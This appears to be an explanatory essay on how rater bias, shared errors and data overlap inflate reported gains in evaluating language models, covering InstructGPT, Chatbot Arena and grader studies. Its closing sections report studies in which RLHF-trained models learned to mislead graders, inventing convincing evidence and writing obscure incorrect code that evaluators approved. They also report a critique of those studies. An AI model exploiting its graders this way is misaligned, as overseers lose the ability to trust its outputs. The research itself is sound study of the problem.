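The two developers see the same agreement and the same gain, but a third of the first developer's gain is inflation, while all of the second's is real. Agreement depends only on the sum of Var(q) and Var(b), so a third developer with a Var(q) of 0 and a Var(b) of 1.5 would also find a correlation of 0.6 and a gain of 1.68, all of it inflation. Published agreement rates, such as those for the InstructGPT raters, therefore put no upper limit on inflation.

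### How screening and training can raise agreement without accuracy

Developers often hire raters whose answers on a trial task match the researchers' own. This removes careless applicants, but it can also remove accurate ones. Suppose the researchers mislabel 20 of 100 pass/fail items because confident prose impresses them. Some applicants are 85 percent accurate and make independent mistakes. Others share the researchers' bias and differ from their labels only through random slips on 10 percent of items.

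| Applicants | Accuracy | Match with researchers | Agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 85% | 71% | 75% |
| Same leaning as the researchers | 74% | 90% | 82% |

With a hiring threshold of 80 percent, the developer would hire only the less accurate applicants. They would also agree with one another more, which the developer might take as a sign that the screening had worked.

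Giving all raters the same instructions can have a similar effect by turning personal taste into shared bias. Suppose that t (with a variance of 0.3) arises in the first developer's pool because some raters reward long answers and others mark them down. The developer then tells everyone to reward length. If the spread of ratings stays the same, the 0.3 moves from t to b, and the correlation between raters rises from 0.60 to 0.72. Each rater's correlation with real quality stays at 0.63, and the ratio of reported to real gain rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Better instructions, such as telling raters to check a dose against a reference, would raise both agreement and accuracy, so the agreement figure alone cannot show which kind of instructions the raters received.

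The same ambiguity arises with SummEval, a widely used set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts rated the summaries in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's earlier scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, notes that their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The experts may have corrected real oversights or moved towards their colleagues' opinions, and either would raise alpha.

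### What repeated ratings by one grader add

Having a grader rate the same outputs twice separates noise from taste. Two ratings by one person share q, b and t. With the first developer's variances (0.3 for t and 0.7 for e), they correlate at 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.72, compared with 0.60 for two different people. Taste accounts for the difference of 0.12, and noise accounts for the 0.28 between 0.72 and 1.

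Human preferences can be unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. When their first preference had been slight, they chose the same answer in 17 of 29 cases, or 59 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The team therefore tested its models only on strong preferences. Some weak preferences may be what *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls non-attitudes, answers people make up when asked that don't reflect a lasting opinion.

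In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but agreement between raters had an alpha of only 0.33 to 0.61, depending on the question. The raters seem to have had stable but different standards, so asking each of them again would not bring their ratings closer together.

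Standards can also shift over time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. Under the four-part model, this cannot happen if tastes stay fixed, so the annotators' standards must have changed in a similar direction between the two rounds.

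AI judges also vary between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each on spotting summaries that contradict their source. Alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. A majority vote over three runs raised Qwen 3's balanced accuracy from 79.4 to 80.6 percent. Switching off random sampling, which makes a model give the same verdict every time, did not improve its accuracy, which was 79.2 percent.

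A judge can be consistently biased. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often favoured an answer because of its position, even though their repeated verdicts had an alpha above 0.95. Each pair appeared in reverse order in half the trials, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer 50 percent of the time. The two judges' rates differed from that by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

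### Why adding graders helps less than it seems

A larger panel is a natural response to imperfect graders, but its value depends on whether their errors are independent. If each grader's error has variance v and any two graders' errors correlate at r, the error of an n-person average has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m fully independent graders would have an error variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of graders:

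n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten graders at r = 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent graders. A hundred count as about 1.98, and no panel can count as more than 1 / r, which is 2.

The r in this formula is the correlation between graders' errors, not between their ratings. For both developers above, graders' ratings have a correlation of 0.6. In the first developer's pool, 0.5 of the error variance of 1.5 is shared, so r is one third and ten graders count as 2.5 independent graders. The second developer's graders make independent errors, so ten of them count as ten. Calculating r therefore requires trusted labels to identify errors.

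*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and a predicted 94 percent for nine independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent.

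Ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 by the same method. This comparison favours people, because a mistake that most annotators make becomes the correct answer by definition, and any AI judge that avoids it is marked wrong.

More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known winners. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges (91.5 against 93.3 percent). This effective number of judges measures the panel's independence but not the competence of its members, which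 the panel also needs.

Ignoring the correlation between votes on the same answer pair makes weak evidence look strong. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, each with votes from ten weaker judges. In one category, the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of samples when all 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but in 52 percent when each pair was treated as one observation. Treating each pair as one observation gives a more accurate margin of error, but it doesn't remove bias.

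### Splitting variance among outputs, raters and groups

Generalizability theory, introduced above as a way to break ratings into components, can do more when the raters come from separately recruited groups. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which lumps all errors into one term. Suppose a second group grades the first developer's outputs, and its bias is as large as the first group's but unrelated to it. If raters also grade some outputs twice, the method would find these variances, besides differences in how harsh raters and groups are overall:

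| Source of variance | Part of the rating | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Output | quality, plus any error common to both groups | 1.0 |
| Output × group | bias specific to one group | 0.5 |
| Output × rater | personal taste | 0.3 |
| Remainder | momentary noise | 0.7 |

With data from only one group, the first two rows merge into a single variance of 1.5, all of which looks like signal. Data from a second group show that a third of this variance is specific to the group recruited. Researchers can also use the components to plan the next study. The average of ten raters from one group would have a reliability of 1.5 / 1.6 = 0.94 for predicting what more raters from that group would say, but only 1.0 / 1.6 = 0.63 for predicting the part common to all groups. Using five raters from each of two groups would raise the second figure to 0.74 with the same number of ratings.

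*How many prompts, models, and runs?* warns that the estimates are imprecise when a source has few levels, and here there are only two groups. It also recommends testing directly whether irrelevant features, such as length, predict the ratings. This test could detect a bias that both groups share, which the table would count as quality.

### Comparing agreement within and between groups

A simpler check compares two correlations. In this example, raters from the same group correlate at 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, and raters from different groups at 1.0 / 2.5 = 0.4. The ratio is 1.5, which is also the ratio of reported to real gain when a new grader from the original pool scores the work. A single overall agreement figure would combine the two correlations and hide this ratio. But if the second group shares half of the first group's bias, the correlation between groups is 0.5 and the ratio falls to 1.2,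 which understates how much the reported gain is inflated.

*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) develops a version of kappa for comparing labels from different groups of raters. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labeled facial expressions in the same videos with the same template.

| Label | Cities | Kappa within each city | Kappa between cities |
|---|---|---|---|
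| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 |

Raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur each had a fairly consistent idea of contentment, but the two ideas had nothing in common. Checking agreement within either city alone would not have shown this. For awe, the low agreement between the cities is mostly due to noise. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two within-city agreement figures corrects for noise and gives 0.69, compared with 0.91 for sadness. Wong and colleagues also warn that unusually high agreement within a crowd can be a sign of collusion or oversimplified guidelines.

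SummEval shows a similar split in the grading of AI outputs. The three experts and five crowdworkers rated all 1,600 summaries under the same written instructions. Narayanan estimates the reliability of the average coherence ratings at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, but the two panels' averages correlated at only 0.04. An AI judge's average correlation across four qualities was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so a developer could call the same judge good or useless depending on the panel.

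Narayanan also found that differences among the 16 systems explained 18 to 34 percent of the variance in the experts' ratings of summaries but about 1 percent in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The source article explained 11 to 16 percent of the variance in the crowd's ratings. The crowdworkers were thus consistent about something other than which system wrote better summaries. By the covariance formula, a model trained on their ratings could get higher ratings from new crowdworkers and almost unchanged ratings from the experts. The data do not prove the experts right, and the panels also differed in procedure, since only the experts saw one another's scores.

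Researchers can run the same comparison on subgroups of an existing pool. *GRASP* (2023) defines the group association index as agreement within a group divided by the group's agreement with everyone else. For ratings of how harmful AI-generated images are, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports an index of 1.03 for Gen Z raters as a whole but 1.38 for Black Gen Z raters, so measuring only a broad group can miss a distinctive subgroup within it.

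Demographic labels may miss much of what separates raters. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) adjusted a reward model's predictions to fit how each of 1,394 people used a 100-point scale, which cut the prediction error by 8.6 percent. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically reliable link to these adjustments, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variance in one of them. The adjustments concern how people use the scale, not which answers they prefer, so the result doesn't rule out group differences in preference.

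## New graders from the same pool

In the worked example, replacing a rater with a colleague from the same pool removed the inflation caused by personal taste but not the inflation caused by shared bias. When OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT in 2022, about 40 contractors had supplied the training feedback and also did the main evaluation. As a check, Ouyang and colleagues made the same kind of replacement by hiring a second group from the same vendors, the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. These held-out graders had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test that the first group had to pass.

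### What InstructGPT's held-out graders preferred

Both groups compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-3 trained on demonstrations the contractors wrote. The held-out graders preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. In a direct comparison of the largest models, the training raters chose InstructGPT's answer over GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers".

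The held-out graders also agreed with one another slightly more often than the training raters did (77.3 percent versus 72.6 percent). Consistent ratings therefore did not depend on the screening test, although these figures do not measure either group's accuracy.

A second experiment tested the reward model instead of the finished system. The researchers divided the training raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four of them and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once, using three random seeds. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by raters in their training groups and 69.6 percent of the choices made by the group left out. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the reward models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing with new raters. The loss of 2.8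 points is larger than the two margins of error combined (0.4 and 0.9), which suggests that the reward models learned a little that was specific to their training raters.

Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that the quirks of 40 individuals explain much of InstructGPT's lead, because new graders shared the preference.

### Why replacing individuals changes so little

The four-part model predicts the same result even for a pool with strong personal tastes and a large shared bias. Training on many people's judgments averages out their personal tastes, as in the earlier example with ten raters. With 40 raters and the same variances, replacing one original rater with a newcomer would reduce the inflation of 0.73 points by only about 0.01, which is too small a change to detect in an evaluation with a margin of error of several percentage points.

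InstructGPT's training differed from this example because, to save money, most comparisons had only one labeler each. But the reward model learned from all the contractors' labels, which averages their tastes in a similar way. The effect is weaker if a few people supply most of the labels. With the same variances, a rater who supplied half of all the training ratings would report a gain 10 percent larger than a newcomer would.

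A similar result from held-out graders is therefore weak evidence about inflation as a whole. InstructGPT's two groups of graders came from one labour market, and Ouyang and colleagues describe their training raters as mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. If people in that market tend to overrate a certain kind of answer, both groups would have overrated it. Both groups would also share the errors that nearly all people make, wherever a developer hires them.

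The researchers' instructions are another possible source of shared bias. Ouyang and colleagues wrote them and settled difficult cases with the raters in a chat room, and they acknowledge that the model is therefore partly aligned to their own preferences. They told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of uncertainty, and they suspect that this taught the model to hedge too much. For example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. New graders who followed the same instruction might well give such an answer credit for its caution.

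During training, raters were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, graders were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those mattered most to the researchers. This reduced the overlap, since a model that had learned only to satisfy the training priorities would lose points in the evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues call the held-out comparison a preliminary experiment and say that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about the right response. The experiment also used models of the GPT-3 generation, which made many obvious mistakes. Current models make fewer such mistakes, so graders' success in spotting them in 2022 is weak evidence about whether similar graders would notice what is wrong with an answer today.

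### When the annotators write the test material

New people made a much larger difference in an earlier study of language datasets. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three datasets of examples written by crowdworkers. OpenBookQA contains science questions, CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences labeled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on examples by some writers and tested it on examples by others. They then compared its accuracy with its accuracy on a random split of the same size, where the same writers could appear in both the training and test sets.

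On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points in all five tests that held out a group of less productive writers. On the other two datasets, it fell in about half of such tests, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

A drop of this kind could also happen because the new writers' questions are harder. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved between 10 and 30 percent of the writer's examples from the test set to the training set, keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were just hard, training on a few more of them should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had benefited from training on that writer's examples, but it barely changed on MNLI. The researchers therefore found clear evidence of annotator bias in two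 of the three datasets.

Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was less affected because it is much larger and its writers shared the work more evenly. MNLI has about 400,000 examples, and its most productive writer supplied about 10 percent of them, while one person wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA's roughly 5,500 examples. When BERT had to identify which of the most productive writers had produced an example from its text alone, it did well on CommonsenseQA and poorly on MNLI. Geva and colleagues recommend that dataset builders use different annotators for the training and test sets.

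The recommendation also applies to ratings, but we can't use the 23-point drop on OpenBookQA to estimate how far a chatbot's win rate would fall under new graders. A writer's habits become part of the examples. If someone always makes the correct option a little longer than the others, for instance, the model can learn a shortcut that works only on that person's questions. Raters leave no such trace because they only choose between answers the model wrote. New writers also change the test questions, while new raters can judge the same outputs as the old ones.

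Some contractors who rate a model's answers also write demonstrations for it to imitate, as InstructGPT's did. The model picks up their style, and they may then prefer answers that sound like their own. InstructGPT's held-out graders had written no demonstrations, yet their preferences were similar to those of the contractors who had, which is some evidence against this effect too.

Researchers still often let the same annotators appear in both the training and test sets. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, trained models to predict how individual people would rate texts for qualities such as politeness and toxicity. No text appeared in both sets, but the annotators overlapped by 85 to 92 percent in four of the five datasets and by 40 percent in the toxicity data. This overlap is reasonable for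 a model meant to learn each person's habits. However, Xu and colleagues describe the evaluation as a test on new content and unfamiliar annotators, and in four of the datasets few annotators were unfamiliar. Reporting errors separately for familiar and unfamiliar annotators would show how much a model's accuracy depends on having seen a person's earlier ratings.

### Who graded other early systems

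Other early projects that trained language models on human feedback made different choices about their graders. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting its sources. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) trained a general chatbot. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) used written comments on summaries instead of rankings.

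| Project | Final graders | Instructions or procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | The project's own labelers | Detailed instructions, with training to match the researchers' judgments |
| Nakano and colleagues, compared with answers by human demonstrators | Contractors | Same procedure as for the training comparisons |
| Nakano and colleagues, compared with Reddit answers | Newly hired contractors | Minimal instructions, with citations removed |
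| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Uncertain comparisons discarded, as in training |
| *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* | Two authors who had written none of the feedback | Graders saw the post and the summaries |

An earlier OpenAI project gave Stiennon and colleagues a reason to work closely with their labelers. In that project, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a model whose summaries the labelers rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor. The labelers liked summaries that copied text from the original, and they often disagreed with the researchers. More labelers from the same pool would probably have approved of the summaries too. The researchers noticed the problem because they also read the summaries and judged them by a different standard.

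Stiennon and colleagues responded by bringing the labelers' standard closer to their own. They defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", gave labelers regular feedback and monitored how often labelers agreed with them. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. If the researchers were right about what makes a good summary, this approach improved both the training data and the evaluation. But the same labelers produced both, so any blind spots they picked up from the researchers would affect both and could not be detected from the project's own ratings.

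The summarisation project also measured how much summary length might have inflated its results, since training on feedback had taught the models to write longer summaries. Adjusting statistically for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 percent. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

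It is unclear how much of this effect counts as bias, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues call the balance between length and coverage an arbitrary decision. New labelers who also preferred longer summaries would not have exposed the effect. Adjusting for length can expose it without new labelers, but adjustment works only for traits that researchers think to measure.

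Nakano and colleagues hired new graders for one of their two main comparisons. They worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users want, so they recruited contractors who had never seen those criteria and gave them much shorter instructions. These graders preferred WebGPT's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. In the other comparison, graders following the training procedure preferred WebGPT's answers to those of human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. We can't tell from these figures whether the new graders were more generous, because the two groups compared WebGPT's answers with different answers. To isolate the effect of the graders, both groups would have to judge both comparisons.

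The researchers put more trust in the comparison with demonstrators. The graders in that comparison could check the quoted sources, while the new contractors saw answers without references and had a harder time judging whether they were true. The researchers removed the references to make the comparison with Reddit answers fairer, since those rarely cite sources, but WebGPT's style still differed from that of Reddit users. The new graders were more independent of the training but less able to detect factual errors, so a disagreement between the two groups could have come from either difference.

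WebGPT's development involved another form of overlap, in which judgments collected for evaluation became training data. The team collected many comparisons to evaluate trial versions and choose settings, then added them to the reward model's training data to avoid wasting them. The team trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and reserved another 5,500 for evaluation.

Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers' choices to calculate Elo scores, which are chess-style ratings based on wins and losses. In both training and evaluation, they discarded comparisons where the worker was unsure which answer was better. Nakano and colleagues instead counted a tie as half a win. This difference affects the size of a reported gain. Suppose 40 percent of graders prefer the new system, 20 percent prefer the old one and 40 percent are unsure. Discarding the unsure votes gives the new system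 a win rate of 67 percent, while counting them as half a win gives 60 percent.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, two of the paper's authors wrote the feedback and two others graded the improved summaries. This kept the first pair's personal tastes out of the grading. But all four worked on the same project, so they probably had similar ideas about what makes a good summary and an interest in the method's success.

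### Voters whose data developers can train on

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The operators combine the votes into a leaderboard that developers and the press follow closely. Developers can obtain some of the data and train on it, so the visitors who rank the models may also supply data used to train them.

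Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million of these contests. Developers who ran their own models received every prompt that visitors sent to those models. Other developers could request 20 percent of the data on their models, including the votes. The researchers estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent.

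To measure the effect of this access, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in their mix of training data. Arena conversations made up 0, 30 and 70 percent of the three mixes. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. The researchers also tested the copies' general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key.

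| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent in relative terms, while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The exam result only weakly supports that conclusion, because practice in answering visitors' questions could make a model more useful without teaching it more facts for an exam. The win rate may have risen because the model learned a style that the judge rates highly, became familiar with the kinds of question visitors ask, or became better at answering them.

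A model trained on Arena data may also have seen some of the questions before. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. Part of the advantage of Arena data is therefore closer to leaked test questions than to shared judgments.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the 112 percent gain comes from a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes, and does not represent the live site. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings of models correlate at 98.6 percent with the Arena's, but a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that visitors would reward this particular training as much as GPT-4o did. LMArena's reply contains no measurement of that effect either,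 so the size of the gain in human votes remains unknown. Both sides have a stake in the result, since LMArena operates the leaderboard and several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

They also disagree about private testing. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models before it released Llama 4. A developer who tries many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, since the winner's votes are probably a little too favourable. LMArena puts this advantage at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which means winning about 51.6 percent of votes instead of 50. It says the advantage disappears as new visitors vote. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to label the score provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release.

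Fresh votes correct for luck, as a second rating of the winning answer did in the worked example, but not for tastes that the site's visitors share. According to Singh and colleagues, the visitors lean towards software developers, and a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A model developer who picks the most popular of 27 versions is partly picking the one that best suits this audience, and later visitors with the same tastes will keep confirming the choice. LMArena argues that any sizeable boost must come from real improvements to a model, which is true if quality means these visitors' approval.

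## Errors that new human graders also make

Replacing a grader removes an error only if the new grader is less likely to make it. Arena visitors, contractors and computer science students have different tastes, but they can all miss a false claim in fluent, confident prose if they read quickly and don't already know the answer. In the four-part model, an error that nearly everyone makes is part of every pool's shared bias.

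Adding graders can make the result worse. Suppose each grader has a 60 percent chance of missing a certain false claim, independently of the others. The majority of a three-person panel will miss it 65 percent of the time, and the majority of an eleven-person panel 75 percent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when people labelled rare events, a group's consensus was more accurate than one member's judgment in most conditions, but in the two most extreme conditions the error rate rose with the number of judgments. People also missed a larger share of the events when the events were rarer. If graders of AI outputs behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of a system's errors as it makes fewer of them.

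Researchers can detect errors that all graders share by comparing human approval of the system's outputs with known correct answers that the graders cannot see. If approval rises much more than correctness during training, the approval figures overstate the gain in correctness. Researchers also need to measure the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that graders accept, because approval can also rise when graders get better at recognising correct answers.

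### How confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many of its errors people notice. They used hidden instructions to make five language models answer in different styles, including authoritative and cautious. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

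| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the three styles in opposite orders by number of errors. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, while the researchers found the most there. The researchers' figures are rough, because 300 answers in five styles leave only about 60 per style, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither the rough figures nor the difference in length is likely to explain why crowdworkers marked so few of the errors in assertive answers.

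Agreement between the crowdworkers would not have revealed the problem. Earlier in the study, their agreement on factual errors had an AC1 of 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues consider good. Asking for a separate verdict on accuracy did not fully solve the problem. When crowdworkers saw an answer paired with a different question, they rightly marked it as less relevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it. Swapping the question cannot make an answer's statements false, so a poor overall impression probably influenced their judgment of the facts.

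A separate group rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded, and factual errors lowered them much less than refusals did. Assertive wording may not have caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. If it did cause them, training on such ratings would make a system more assertive, and new crowdworkers would then miss more of its errors. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that such training makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality ratings, but the models also differed in other ways.

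In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of wording by changing only expressions of certainty, such as "might" or "definitely". Each of their 800 participants read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short scenario. The researchers had planted an error in most of the explanations. Participants reported an error in 40.5 percent of the confidently worded explanations, 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 50.4 percent of the hedged ones. The wording did not significantly change how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system.

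The type of error mattered more than the tone. Participants reported an error in 69 percent of explanations that contradicted themselves, but in only 39 percent of those that left out a necessary step and 15.5 percent of those with no planted error. Omissions were also the hardest type for six AI models. Park and colleagues chose moral questions partly because readers cannot easily check the answers, so tone may matter less for claims that people can look up.

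People also rely too much on confident wording in languages other than English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions and the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. In English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, they relied on confident openings often enough to put them at high risk of accepting wrong answers. In a separate test, 15 percent of GPT-4o's most confidently worded answers were wrong. Participants never saw the full reply, so the experiment measured their trust in the wording rather than their ability to spot a false answer. Still, it suggests that recruiting graders in another country would not remove this bias.

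### Approval and correctness after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback teaches a model to exploit such weaknesses. They distinguished correctness from the ratings of people with limited time, and both from the training reward that stands in for those ratings. These correspond to real quality, rating and reward in the medical example. Besides the programming experiment described earlier, they ran two experiments using QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and asked a small Llama 2 model to choose one and argue for it.

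One QuALITY experiment used a general reward model trained on the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors, and the other used a task-specific model trained on human judgments of QuALITY arguments from an earlier study. The programming experiment used APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 tests each, and rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests.

For the QuALITY answers, Wen and colleagues hired 35 graders through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had dismissed 10 recruits for each task after a training phase, for reasons such as carelessness or blindly agreeing with the model. They paid graders more for correct verdicts and did not tell them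 whether an output came from the model before or after training. Graders judged outputs from both versions on 250 questions from each dataset.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Graders' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
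| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The false approval rate rose by about 24 points on QuALITY and 18 points on APPS. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

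Between 71 and 90 percent of the graders, depending on the experiment, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible graders can't explain the increase. The graders also didn't put in less effort. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for both models, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

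The graders' written explanations give some idea of what misled them. Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. On APPS, the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, so graders relied more on their own tests, which were usually simple, like the two tests in the training reward. One incorrect program passed all four tests a grader wrote for it but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

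These experiments had different kinds of overlap. On QuALITY, the training judgments came from Arena visitors or an earlier study, and the final ratings came from separately recruited graders with different instructions. Any inflation there came mostly from errors that the groups had in common. On APPS, the similarity between the reward and the graders' checks was deliberate, so we cannot infer from the result how similar a developer's training reward and final graders would normally be.

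Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On QuALITY, the reward ignored the quality of the argument, so graders often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, which counted as disapproval. False approvals increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. A researcher who ranked the training methods by their gain in approval would put the imperfect rewards ahead of the correctness reward. This is the same kind of reversal as in the earlier example with the flagging assistant, but with real graders.

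### Problems with the QuALITY and APPS experiments

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that errors in the code may explain much of this result. When they reran one of the experiments with the original setup, they also saw the training reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. However, their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 percent of answers, whatever the question. The starting model that the original team had released already chose B 88.5 percent of the time.

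Chandna and colleagues then found two problems in the QuALITY experiments. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument but not the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model being trained received only the short opening of each passage, because the code cut off the rest. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the correct answer, it answered no for 86 to 88 percent of the examples. The model being trained therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate, but its arguments could still become more persuasive.

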